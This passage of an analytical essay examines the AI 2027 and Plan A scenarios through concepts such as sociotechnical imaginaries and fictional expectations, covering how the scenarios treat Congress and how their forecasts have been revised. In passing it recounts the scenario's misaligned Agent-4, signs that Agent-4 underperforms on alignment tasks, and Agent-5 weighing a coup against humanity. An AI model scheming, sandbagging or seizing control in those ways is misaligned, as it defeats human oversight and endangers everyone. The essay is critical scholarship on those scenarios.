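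Much of AI 2027 consists of expectations in this sense. For example, the prediction that Agent-2 will triple the pace of AI research is a dated claim about a capability. Unusually, its authors want publishing the most important of these expectations to help stop them from coming true. This might not work, since a reader who learns that AI will soon outperform everyone may decide to invest in it. The sociology of expectations explains such effects well, and it explains Aschenbrenner's combination of an essay and an investment fund even better.

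It fits Plan A less well. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into a more compelling plan. He may underrate his own wish to persuade, since he also hopes that a panicking president will have heard of the plan. But the citizens' dividend and the dozens of companies that catch up with the leaders have a purpose beyond winning support for one project. They are part of an idea of how people should live with AI, which is the kind of idea the concept of an imaginary was made to describe.

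The sociologist Jens Beckert developed the concept of "fictional expectations" to explain decisions under capitalism. An investor often has to decide on a new technology without being able to calculate whether it will make money, because nothing similar enough has happened before. Beckert argues that people in this position imagine a future and act as if it were going to come true. By "fictional" he means that people treat the expectation as real for a purpose while knowing that it may not happen, not that it is false.

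Beckert's concept of fictional expectations explains how a detailed scenario can affect people who don't believe the details, which the other two concepts leave rather unclear. Players in the tabletop exercises start in April 2027 and behave as if the earlier events had happened. The president Kokotajlo imagines will have no reliable probability of catastrophe to consult and may act on whatever story is available. But because a fictional expectation can be held by one person for an afternoon, the concept is less useful for explaining why a whole country stays attached to a vision for decades, as South Koreans did with "atoms for development".

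Futures Garden notes that Jasanoff carefully distinguishes imaginaries from ideologies, policies and plans, but not from related ideas about expectations. Later scholars have done more to distinguish imaginaries from those ideas.

### Criticisms of the concept

Hendriks and colleagues are broadly sympathetic to the concept, but they warn that researchers can apply it repeatedly without much thought, cutting it off from the theory it came from. They selected 306 of 612 candidate articles for close review and dropped the rest, mainly because those articles mentioned imaginaries only in passing or summarized the concept without using it. They point out that many of the dropped articles were built around other concepts, so the exclusions do not show that half the field is careless.

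They also find that researchers have often identified the same family of imaginaries, which share a faith in progress and in technology as the solution to social problems, but have less often explained why these imaginaries last. Identifying techno-optimism in Plan A would repeat a familiar finding. It would be more interesting to explain why people who fear that superintelligence could kill everyone still want to build it by 2040.

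The reviewers also complain that fewer than ten of the studies they collected examine historical imaginaries, while most of the others deal with material from the 2000s and 2010s. Jasanoff says that imaginaries are durable, which is hard to establish for a recently published document.

A harsher criticism is that the concept now covers any vision of the future. Hendriks and colleagues don't go that far, and they treat many of the newer uses as improvements. But Jasanoff herself, in a passage that Carrigan quotes, warns against raising "any and every act of projection or prediction" to the status of an imaginary.

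Barkett analyzes two essays by two executives and concludes that their companies construct sociotechnical imaginaries. The similarity between the rival companies' essays is some evidence of a shared vision. But Barkett acknowledges that his method cannot show whether audiences accept, resist or reinterpret what they read. He therefore shows that the visions are public and backed by powerful companies, but not that they are collectively held beyond those companies.

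Carrigan's most useful point is that a vision can meet each clause of the definition to a different degree. It may be very public but hardly institutional, or the reverse, so two visions called imaginaries may have little in common. Scholars of AI scenarios could largely avoid this problem by saying which clauses a text meets, and how well, before calling it an imaginary.

### A verdict on each text

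AI 2027 does not meet the 2015 definition. It is public, and Jasanoff's looser wording allows for a warning, but no institution has adopted the future it describes in any lasting way, and its authors hope none will. It is best described as a set of expectations framed as a warning. The belief that AGI is near and will decide who holds power comes closer to being an imaginary, because large companies and parts of the American government act on something like it. AI 2027 expresses that belief but did not create it, and many people who hold the belief want a future that its authors would consider a disaster.

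Plan A is a vanguard vision. It describes a desirable society that people would reach through technology, and it meets those parts of the definition more clearly than AI 2027 does. But it lacks wide acceptance and institutions. Its vision would become an imaginary if the United States and China paid inspectors to check each other's data centers and people in both countries came to regard this as the normal way to develop AI, even if superintelligence arrived in a year other than 2040.

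## How values and omissions are read from a scenario

Scenario writers seldom state the values behind their scenarios, so scholars must infer those values from the text. One common method is discourse analysis, the systematic study of how people write or talk about a subject.

The scholar first chooses the texts and explains the choice, because a different selection might give a different result. The scholar should then settle on one set of questions for all the texts before starting to read. Otherwise, the scholar may be tempted to pick for each text only the question that shows it in the worst light.

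Then the scholar codes the passages, which means labeling each one that bears on a question. In AI 2027, the President considers nationalizing OpenBrain, and advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it. That passage might get the label "who decides". The scene in which a committee votes 6–4 on whether to keep using Agent-4 might get the same label.

After labeling the passages, the scholar can compare the texts one question at a time and then infer the social order each text takes for granted, such as who is supposed to make decisions and who is supposed to live with them. This inference is the least certain step, because two readers can agree that the President follows his advisers but disagree about whether the writers find this normal, regrettable or merely likely. Having a second person code the same text independently can show how often such disagreements occur, but it can't resolve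 them.

### Three manifestos about AI risk

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, used a version of this method to compare three groups' writing about the risks of AI. Existential-risk proponents warn that AGI could wipe out humanity. Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible and see regulation as a threat. Critical AI scholars are more concerned with harms AI already causes, such as surveillance, labor exploitation and racial bias.

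The analysis covers one text from each group, preferably from a prominent organization that publishes its research agenda in the style of a manifesto. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents the existential risk group, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents the critical scholars. Accelerationists have few formal organizations, so the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents them.

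Oldenburg and Papyshev then asked about four dimensions of each text: its vision of the future, its view of the social order, the role it gives to science and technology, and how far it thinks people can change what happens. Their answers were roughly these:

| Question | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What future does the text hope for? | Humanity survives, which has to come before anything else | Unlimited growth and abundance | Technology serves marginalized communities, who can also refuse it |
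| Who has power, and who wins or loses? | Whoever controls superintelligence gains briefly; if it is misaligned, everyone loses | Entrepreneurs and engineers drive progress; regulators and skeptics hold it back | Elites have too much power; communities should share in research and get paid for it |
| What is the role of science and technology? | AI takes over research, and humans can no longer follow it | Technology can solve every material problem | Technology is political, and its effects depend on who uses it and how |
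| Can people change the outcome? | Yes, if governments quickly agree on a global "off switch" | Yes, if governments leave markets alone | Yes, if communities organize and redistribute power |

Their main finding is that all three texts are deterministic, in that each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy it recommends. They argue that this narrows the policies governments will consider. They prefer what they call pragmatic governance, in which officials try out rules on a small scale, record the harm AI actually does and revise the rules accordingly.

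Oldenburg and Papyshev's word "deterministic" seems too strong. Someone who says that a bridge will collapse unless the city repairs it doesn't think the collapse is inevitable. MIRI and DAIR both want their readers to change what happens, and DAIR explicitly rejects the idea that technology follows a fixed course, as Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge. By their standard, any urgent warning would seem to count as deterministic. Their claim that each text offers only one way out is more persuasive. A reader who accepts MIRI's view that only a global off switch will work has little reason to care about more modest rules.

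Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same kind of thinking in government policy. For example, the European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into risk categories in advance, and a 2023 American executive order made the computing power used to train a model a trigger for regulation. But a policy can resemble a manifesto without having been influenced by it. They say they can't tell how these ideas reach policymakers, and they suggest interviewing the people involved.

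They also describe their study as a snapshot of current views, not a survey of every position. One text per group is very little evidence, since Andreessen's manifesto shows what he believed in 2023 and only suggests what other accelerationists believe. They sorted the groups by attitude to risk, so the groups were bound to disagree about it. The shared determinism is not quite a discovery either, because they set out to study how the groups "construct AI's future as inevitable". They describe neither a coding scheme nor a second reader, so it is hard for others to check the result by repeating the work.

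A manifesto is also unusually easy to read for values, because its author states them. Andreessen begins many sentences with "We believe". A scenario may consist largely of events that its writers dread, as AI 2027 does, and treating the winners in such a scenario as the writers' heroes would badly misread it. The four questions still work for scenarios, but the answers describe only the world of the story. Showing that the writers approve of that world, or think no other is possible, requires further evidence.

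### When an omission reveals a value

Critics often rely on what a scenario leaves out. Omissions are harder to interpret than what is included, because every text leaves out almost everything. An actor can also be missing in a weaker sense, when the story mentions them but they have no effect on events.

Scenario writers sometimes say they left an actor out because they think it won't make a difference. This is a causal prediction, and it may be right or wrong like any other.

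In other cases the story depends on something that the writers never state. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario "implicitly assumes" that the leading AI quickly gains "godlike economic and destructive powers". The writers describe and defend the AI's rise, but they say much less about why nobody's defenses keep up with it. By late 2029 their world has cures for most diseases, yet in 2030 a dozen engineered diseases kill nearly everyone. They could answer, perhaps rightly, that by then the AI controls the medicine too, but then the ending depends on an assumption about defense as well as on how clever the AI is. Buterin adds that his arguments are stronger if AI takes longer to arrive, presumably because people would have more time to prepare.

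Often an omission only limits a scenario's scope, but it can also reflect a judgement about what matters. AI 2027 skips most of OpenBrain's smaller model releases "for brevity", which isn't evidence of a value. The AI Futures Project made such a judgement when it left out details of the Chinese AI's goals because, as it explains in a note to the race ending, "it didn't seem important".

The division into three cases and the five tests below for telling them apart are new proposals. They do not come from Oldenburg and Papyshev and are not established in STS.

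1. Search the whole text, including the notes and appendices, for the missing actor and for any reason why they play so small a part.
2. If the writers give a reason, ask what evidence would show it to be wrong. If some evidence could, they have made a causal judgement, and a critic should answer it with evidence.
3. Add the actor to the story and follow the story's own rules. If the outcome changes and the writers never explained why they left the actor out, they have probably made an unstated assumption. If nothing that matters changes, the omission is a limit of scope.
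4. See whether the writers apply their reason evenly. If they drop one actor for being slow and keep another who is just as slow, slowness can't be the whole explanation.
5. Find out what the writers say they want, in the scenario or elsewhere.

Only the last two tests give much reason to talk about values. Even then, ignorance, habit or the tastes of the expected readers may explain the omission just as well.

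### Congress and the courts in AI 2027

In the scenario, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the American government in February 2027. It wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". According to a footnote, Congress and the courts couldn't stop the company because both are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and too far out of the loop.

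Congress appears in the story more often than this suggests. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 may be misaligned. The tech industry and the intelligence agencies reply that America has to win the race. Legislators don't believe them and subpoena officials, executives and safety researchers. In the slowdown ending, Congress also approves payments to people who have lost their jobs. But nothing Congress does stops OpenBrain or visibly changes its course.

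The footnote cites no sources, but evidence could disprove most of its reasons. For example, anyone can look up how long Congress took to pass earlier technology laws, or how often the courts have ruled against a president on national security.

"Out of the loop" is a different sort of reason, because it depends on someone keeping information from Congress. In January 2027, about 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, they come from the White House, the Departments of Defense and Energy, and two agencies that deal with AI safety and cybersecurity, and none comes from Congress or the courts. So part of Congress's weakness in the story results from secrecy, and a law requiring companies to report such models could reduce it.

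By the story's own logic, Congress might change the outcome without passing any law. The two endings divide at a single vote of the committee that oversees OpenBrain, which is 6–4 for continuing in one ending and 6–4 for slowing down in the other. If two members switch sides, the story moves to the ending in which humanity survives. In that ending, the committee votes to slow down partly because of "immense public pressure", which hostile hearings in Congress could easily increase. The footnote covers only whether Congress could stop OpenBrain, which is much harder.

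AI 2027 does not apply its reasons quite evenly. Bureaucracy and procurement rules also slow the Pentagon's early work with OpenBrain, yet the military remains important throughout. The courts seem weak against OpenBrain but not against the government. If the President tried to take data centers from the other AI companies and they resisted, it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". In the slowdown ending, he gets their computing power partly because they agree not to sue.

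There may be a good legal reason for this difference. A company whose data center the government seizes has an obvious case to bring, while a citizen who fears a misaligned AI may have none until it has harmed someone. But this reason isn't in the scenario, so readers have to supply it.

The AI Futures Project probably cares more about legislatures than a critic of AI 2027 might conclude. In an appendix on who rules the future, it suggests that Congress could have real influence if the committee controlling AI were split. It also says it would be "progress" if control passed to Congress, because a larger group is more likely to include people who care about outsiders.

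The footnote is therefore best read as a causal judgement, probably a sincere one. It seems to rest on an unstated assumption that Congress would start to act only once the emergency had begun. A statute can take years to pass, but an official who already has the power to inspect or fine a company may be able to use it within days. "Too slow" is therefore a good argument against relying on a new law in 2027, but a much weaker one against relying on existing law.

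A causal judgement can also become a justification. During the 2028 election campaign in AI 2027, the opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be "much too slow". The footnote uses slowness to explain why Congress won't be in charge, whereas the Vice President uses it to argue that Congress shouldn't be. AI 2027 doesn't endorse his argument, but a real politician who had read the scenario could make the same one.

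### What legislatures had done by late 2026

Some legislatures did act before 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the month OpenBrain trains Agent-2 in the story. Illinois legislators took up a bill, SB 315. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from companies that provide general-purpose models, fine them, and if necessary order a model off the European market.

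The footnote is about Congress and the American courts, so none of this refutes it. A duty to publish plans and report incidents also wouldn't stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4. The EU's powers are stronger, but they apply mainly to models a company offers in Europe. OpenBrain doesn't deploy its best models there, which Kokotajlo and Lifland give as the reason the EU knows so little about them.

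The laws are evidence against the broader claim that legislatures will always act too late to matter. They also slightly weaken the "out of the loop" argument, since at least some officials outside the White House would learn from incident reports what was going on.

The writers seem to have expected some state laws to have an effect. The same footnote lists favors that the White House could do for OpenBrain, including preempting state legislation (overriding it with federal rules), which would be of little use if the state laws had no effect.

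But the White House might not manage this alone. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* describes how members of Congress tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. It argues that any new moratorium on state AI laws would probably have to come with substantive federal rules, because Republicans would need the votes of several Democratic senators under the normal procedure. A divided Congress may be unable either to stop an AI company or to exempt it from state AI laws.

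The footnote would prove wrong if Congress or a court halted a leading company's work on its most advanced model, or delayed it for a long time, while the White House wanted it to continue. A state reporting law falls far short of halting or delaying that work.

### Two objections

Some readers will object that this kind of inquiry commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it comes from. For example, the claim that Congress is slow is equally true or false whether it comes from former AI company employees or a senator.

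A critic can't disprove the dates in AI 2027 by describing its writers' values. But the writers' assumptions are the evidence for what kind of society the story treats as normal, which is a separate question.

Where a claim comes from also matters somewhat when it rests on judgement instead of data. The footnote gives no sources, so readers have to trust the writers' sense of how Washington works. Congressional staffers took part in the exercises, which is a reason to trust it, but the team later admitted that American governance is further outside its expertise.

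A forecaster might object that a forecast need only include the actors who change the outcome. A weather forecast, for example, leaves out the people who will be rained on because they don't affect the weather. This rule is sensible, and forecasters need something like it because a scenario can't include everyone.

But deciding who changes the outcome is part of the forecast, and experts disagree about it. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* lists regulation by Congress, tariffs, a terrorist attack and a war among the surprises that could upset the schedule. MIRI calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth", though it thinks the writers know this. If so, they may have given Congress a small role partly to keep the story clear, and not only because of how they expect Congress to act.

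Which groups a scenario can leave out also depends on the outcome it forecasts. If the only question is whether AI will kill everyone, a short list of actors may be enough. But AI 2027 opens with a much broader prediction, that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. In a forecast of that impact, a group can matter because of what happens to it, even if it never influences the race.

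The scenario doesn't follow the rule strictly in any case. It mentions that 10 percent of Americans come to see an AI as a close friend and that the investor Peter Thiel finally gets his flying car, though neither detail affects the ending. Such details make the story more vivid, which is a good reason to include them. But since the scenario has room for them, lack of space can't explain every group it leaves out.

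## How a dated storyline makes one future look inevitable

The AI Futures Project called itself "highly uncertain" when it introduced AI 2027. Many readers still thought the project had named the year AI would overtake humanity. The story's form encourages that reading, whatever its authors believed.

Every chapter has a date. The early chapters cover several months each, and those set in 2027 cover one month each. The story is told in the present tense ("The world sees its first glimpse of AI agents"), which leaves no obvious place for a "probably". It also gives exact quantities, such as 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at about 50 times the speed of human thought in September 2027. Nobody could know such numbers in advance, but they look like measurements. A panel beside the text, which AI Futures Project's *Our first project* lists among the website's "cool features", shows statistics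 that change as the reader scrolls. The reader watches each trend continue, so has little occasion to ask whether it would.

The story also forks very late, in October 2027. By then AI has automated coding, China has stolen an American model, and Agent-4 exists. The committee then decides how fast to proceed. Superintelligence arrives in both endings, so the reader sees a choice only about how it arrives.

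No writer could include every fork, since ten forks with two branches each would make 1,024 stories. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about AI 2027, Lifland said that the team added a second ending partly because a single one might make them look more confident than they were. That helps with the ending, but the first two years of the story still look like the only way to reach either ending.

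### The odds of a whole path

Gary Marcus, who read part of AI 2027 in draft, thinks that it relies on narrative techniques where it should rely on forecasting. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he compares the scenario to the "Linda" problem of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They described a woman named Linda who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Many people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail makes Linda easier to picture, but it can only lower the probability.

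A scenario has the same problem at greater length. The probability of a whole path is the probability of the first step, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose a story has ten steps, each 80 percent likely if the previous ones have happened. The chance that the story is still on course is 51 percent after three steps, 33 percent after five, and about 11 percent after all ten. A reader who finds every step convincing should still consider the whole story very unlikely. For the whole path to have even odds, each step would have to be about 93 percent likely.

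Marcus's own estimate is much lower. He supposes eight critical steps with a 5 percent chance each, treats them as independent, and gets odds of about 4 in 100 billion for all eight happening.

This calculation doesn't work because the steps are not independent. AI that can do all of a company's coding makes AI that can do all of its research much more likely. If eight events each have a 5 percent chance, the chance that all of them happen can be as high as 5 percent, if they always occur together. Marcus says he assumes independence for simplicity, but the assumption can change the answer by a factor of more than a billion.

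He also wavers about what happens when a step fails, saying in one place that the later events get "moved back" and in another that the entire scenario falls apart. Suppose that each of the same ten steps has a 20 percent chance of causing a six-month delay and no chance of stopping the story. The original schedule still has only an 11 percent chance of holding, but the average delay is just one year, and there is about a two in three chance that the delay is a year or less. Showing that AI 2027's dates are very unlikely therefore does not show that its events are very unlikely.

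The objection is decisive against the exact path, which includes humanlike creatures that Agent-4 keeps as something like pets in 2035. It is much weaker against a broad claim such as "AGI will arrive by 2030", which many different paths could make true. But readers take in the broad claim through the narrow one. After following one route to AGI in great detail, they may feel they have a good sense of how likely AGI is, even though they have mostly learned about that route.

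### What the authors say about the year

Lifland accepts that adding detail makes a scenario less likely. He told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. For example, they forced themselves to specify exactly what goals the misaligned AIs would have, and he recalls giving that guess perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right.

He also points out a difficulty that Marcus doesn't discuss. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each month of some wild event. In any given month, most likely nothing wild happens, so a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will write 30 quiet months. But the chance of at least one wild event in 30 months is about 60 percent, so the most probable single story would be misleading about what to expect. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably should have included more strange events, though he knows each one would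 have given critics something to quote.

The choice of 2027 was a compromise. When the project began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. By publication his median had slipped to 2028, and the other authors' medians were later. The team kept 2027 because most of them still considered it about the most likely single year, and also, as Alexander admitted in *Introducing AI 2027*, because it "would be annoying to change". A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, and every other year less, can call it the most likely year while still thinking there is an 80 percent chance that AGI won't arrive that year. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case, meaning that events would go more slowly in about four out of five possible futures.

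None of this is dishonest, and the team said it at the time, but it affects how much readers can rely on the graphs. Lifland says that the compute forecast went more or less directly into the story. But the story came before the timelines forecast, and moving the arrival of AGI by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting. The timelines forecast therefore mainly explained the team's reasoning and changed the plot very little.

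The forecast was also less certain than the story. Marcus notes that all three forecasters in the appendix thought automated coding could come much later, even after 2050, and only one gave it an even chance by 2027. FutureSearch, which helped write that forecast, thought an early date was less likely than the AI Futures team did.

Lifland and his coauthors have a better defense in the idea behind scenario scrutiny, that writing out a concrete path exposes contradictions. They tried for some time to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but could not find one whose geopolitics seemed realistic to them. Lifland regards this as something they learned. The exercise could also mislead them, because their failure to find a realistic ending may mean that none exists or only that they missed it.

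### How the dates have moved

The project has published unusually detailed accounts of how its forecasts have changed. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland have, at different times, thought there was an even chance of AGI. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported.

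| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft of AI 2027 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

When Lifland wrote the first draft of a story about 2027, his median forecast for AGI was 2038. That median fell by seven years in the 15 months before publication. He attributes part of the change to an early version of the timelines model and to better test results than he had expected. He doesn't remember exactly why he moved from 2038 to 2035, but thinks it was partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines. People normally learn from colleagues this way, but it can also lead a group to become convinced of something without good evidence.

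When the AI Futures Project published later dates in early 2026, several newspapers reported them as a retreat. The project complained that the Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror had implied it was once confident about 2027, and that some reports had exaggerated the change by comparing its old most likely year with its new median. The complaint is fair, but a project that puts a year in its title can expect such coverage. Lifland concedes that the name helped fix attention on the date more than the team had anticipated.

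Then the dates moved much earlier again. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial, deliberate slowdown. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

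Their main reason was a report by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of this speedup by November.

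A surprise of that size should change a forecaster's mind, but it depends heavily on one estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, and the case for such a sudden revision would be much weaker. The authors published in a hurry because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that the modeling might contain errors, though they doubted these would undermine the main conclusions.

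The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 percent. He worries that people are starting to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He wants plans that work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027. This is good advice, but it is difficult to follow when the best-known story gives only one date.

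### How the authors graded AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events through the end of 2025. They estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65 percent as fast as forecast, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. In July 2026 they revised the figure to about 75 percent. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures one counts and how one combines them.

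AI 2027's detailed predictions have had mixed results. The scenario predicted that models would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on whether it is compared with a typical run of the authors' model or with the curve on a graph they had shared, which contained an error that they have since admitted.

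The authors are grading their own work, but they publish the individual scores, and 65 percent is not a flattering mark, though it is good by the ordinary standards of technology forecasting. Marcus had called it a "longshot" that AI would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. He was right to doubt that date, since the authors also found the speedup of research behind schedule. But if METR's estimate is anywhere near correct, he was wrong to suggest that the delay would probably last years or decades.

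A percentage of pace measures how far the world has moved along AI 2027's path, but can't show whether it has taken a different one. The scenario's chapter for mid-2026 has China "wake up" and pull its AI companies together under the state, and the project concedes that this does not seem to have happened. No version of the 75 percent figure includes that miss, because it is unclear how such an event could be scored as a fraction of the expected speed. Kokotajlo tells forecasters to check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", and he judges that they are roughly on track. That judgement is much more about AI capabilities than about politics, where his 2021 essay did worst.

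Since August, the project has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters had previously been unclear, even among themselves, about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing development. The condition makes the forecasts easier to interpret, but it also means the published dates deliberately leave out politics. Anyone who repeats "2027" without the condition presents an estimate of what engineers could do as a prediction of what will happen.

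### Deep hype and the argument that ends other arguments

Some scholars think the sense of inevitability serves the people who finance AI. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which is usually short-lived and ends in disappointment, from "deep hype", which is based on promises to transform civilization at some undefined time. Because nobody can check these promises now, they can keep attracting money and belief for years.

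He argues that uncertainty sustains deep hype. It is unclear what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come, what it will be worth, and how it will affect government, the economy, relations between countries and human survival. "Sociotechnical fictions" make these uncertainties concrete enough for investors and officials to act on. The term extends Beckert's idea of fictional expectations and covers metaphors, prototypes, scenarios and technical documents that imagine things that do not yet exist. People don't recognize these as fiction because they come from within science and technology.

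AI 2027 fits the last part of this description rather well, with its supplements, footnotes and moving statistics, but it fits the rest badly. Deep hype needs vague promises, and AI 2027 made dated ones that its authors then marked as late. They also define their terms closely. Superintelligence, for instance, must exceed the best human by twice the margin that separates the best human from the median one. Belsunces Gonçalves connects AGI with a political program that wants markets free of democratic control, whereas the AI Futures Project calls for a pause and an international agreement. His paper is theoretical and draws on statements by AGI's leading promoters, so it may well describe them better than it describes people who are trying to stop them.

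But one of the project's beliefs has the structure he describes. In January 2026 the project listed the beliefs it had held in April 2025 and still held, starting with the claim that AGI and superintelligence "will eventually be built". The claim has no date, so no missed date can count against it. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to the end of 2030 without having to revise this belief. The claim could still be true, since "there will eventually be another pandemic" can't fail by any particular date either, and most people rightly believe it. But good marks for AI 2027's pace are evidence about the speed of progress, and only weak evidence about whether people could decide to stop.

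The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, is more concerned with how the prospect of AGI affects other debates. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. Its best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about the climate impact of data centers by arguing that people won't organize themselves to solve climate change anyway, so AGI is the best hope of solving it. That argument would justify almost any harm. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, likewise tell readers to ask which social or political problems a person who talks about AGI wants to cover up.

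Whether this priority is a mistake depends partly on the forecast. If AI were likely to take control of the world within five years, it would be reasonable to put most other subjects second. AI Now therefore needs to show that AGI is not close. It cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey dates from early 2025, and a researcher who doubts that scaling is enough may still expect AGI by some other method. AI Now also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which failed to meet its own goals after the American government spent a billion dollars on it, partly from fear of Japan. A technology isn't inevitable just because officials believe it is, as that failure shows, but one failure 40 years ago can't settle what today's systems will do.

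AI Now and Marcus both argue that warnings about superintelligence help the companies building it. Marcus says that stories like AI 2027 make superintelligence seem "inevitable, and unstoppable" and work as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic. This is plausible. Both critics also connect such warnings with American export controls aimed at China, which AI Now describes as increasingly aggressive. But neither shows that officials tightened the controls because of the warnings rather than ordinary rivalry with China. AI Now also claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have sped up the industry as much as anyone, citing a magazine interview with one worried scientist, Geoffrey Hinton. Testing that claim would require finding investors or officials who changed course after reading a warning, and asking whether they then acted to speed up AI development or slow it down.

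### Does Plan A leave the question open?

Plan A seems to answer these critics, because its governments can resist the technology's momentum and agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The date depends on a treaty, inspections and limits on computing power, all of which people could have arranged differently.

It is also closer to what some people who study forecasting recommend. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios and not to plan around a single date. They also want forecasters to ask how the expected course of AI would change under different policies. Plan A and the four shorter scenarios beside it make this comparison, but AI 2027 hardly does until the last few months of its story.

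The charge of inevitability is therefore much weaker against Plan A on when superintelligence arrives, but not on whether it does. Superintelligence still comes, and the title again contains a year. Plan A presents Plan S, which would halt development, as an alternative to the future it recommends.

They could defend this as a causal judgement. A single successful secret project, in any year, would defeat a ban. If a worldwide halt had a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 64 percent chance of collapsing within 50 years. On that view, "eventually" is realistic, and a careful plan for building superintelligence is better than a ban that fails at an unplanned time.

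But Plan A makes this defense harder to use. In its story, the United States and China hold AI at about the level of the best human experts for several years in the mid-2030s, and the checks work. If they can do that until 2040, the story needs a reason why they could not do it until 2060. The agreement might be slowly weakening, or people might want what superintelligence could give them and think it has become safe enough. In the second case, superintelligence arrives in 2040 because somebody decided it should, and a reader can ask who decided and whether the rest of the world agreed.

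## AI companies as the main actors

In AI 2027, a private company called OpenBrain makes many of the most important decisions. The AI Futures Project invented the company "to avoid singling out any one existing company", and put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it.

A lead like that matters far more in the story than it would in most industries, because AI does the research that improves AI. By September 2027, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that pace, a rival three months behind would have about 13 years of progress to catch up on, though AI 2027 projects that Agent-4's type of model will reach its limits well before OpenBrain gets that far.

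AI 2027 can follow one company, OpenBrain, without losing much of the plot. The other American companies have their main scene in July 2027. Their new models are nearly as good as the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, so they ask for regulation that would slow OpenBrain down, but the President already supports OpenBrain. In the slowdown ending, the top five of these companies give up their AGI projects and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, and their leaders join OpenBrain.

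### The view from the research floor

Much of the story takes place among OpenBrain's researchers. By June 2027, they wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress, most of it made by AIs. They burn themselves out because they know these are the last months their work will matter. Important plot events are ones an outsider would never see, such as an internal memo or the discovery that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when researchers add noise to it. Some scenes take place in the White House and Beijing, but officials there mostly react to what OpenBrain has built.

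In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain stops being the protagonist after the committee votes to continue, and the narration moves to the AIs' point of view. Readers follow Agent-4 as it comes to understand its own mind, and Agent-5 as it considers a coup and decides that patience is safer. The September section prepares for this shift by comparing the position of OpenBrain's human staff to that of its board of directors. AI 2027 shows a company losing control of its product, which is not a flattering portrayal.

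### Who knows about Agent-2

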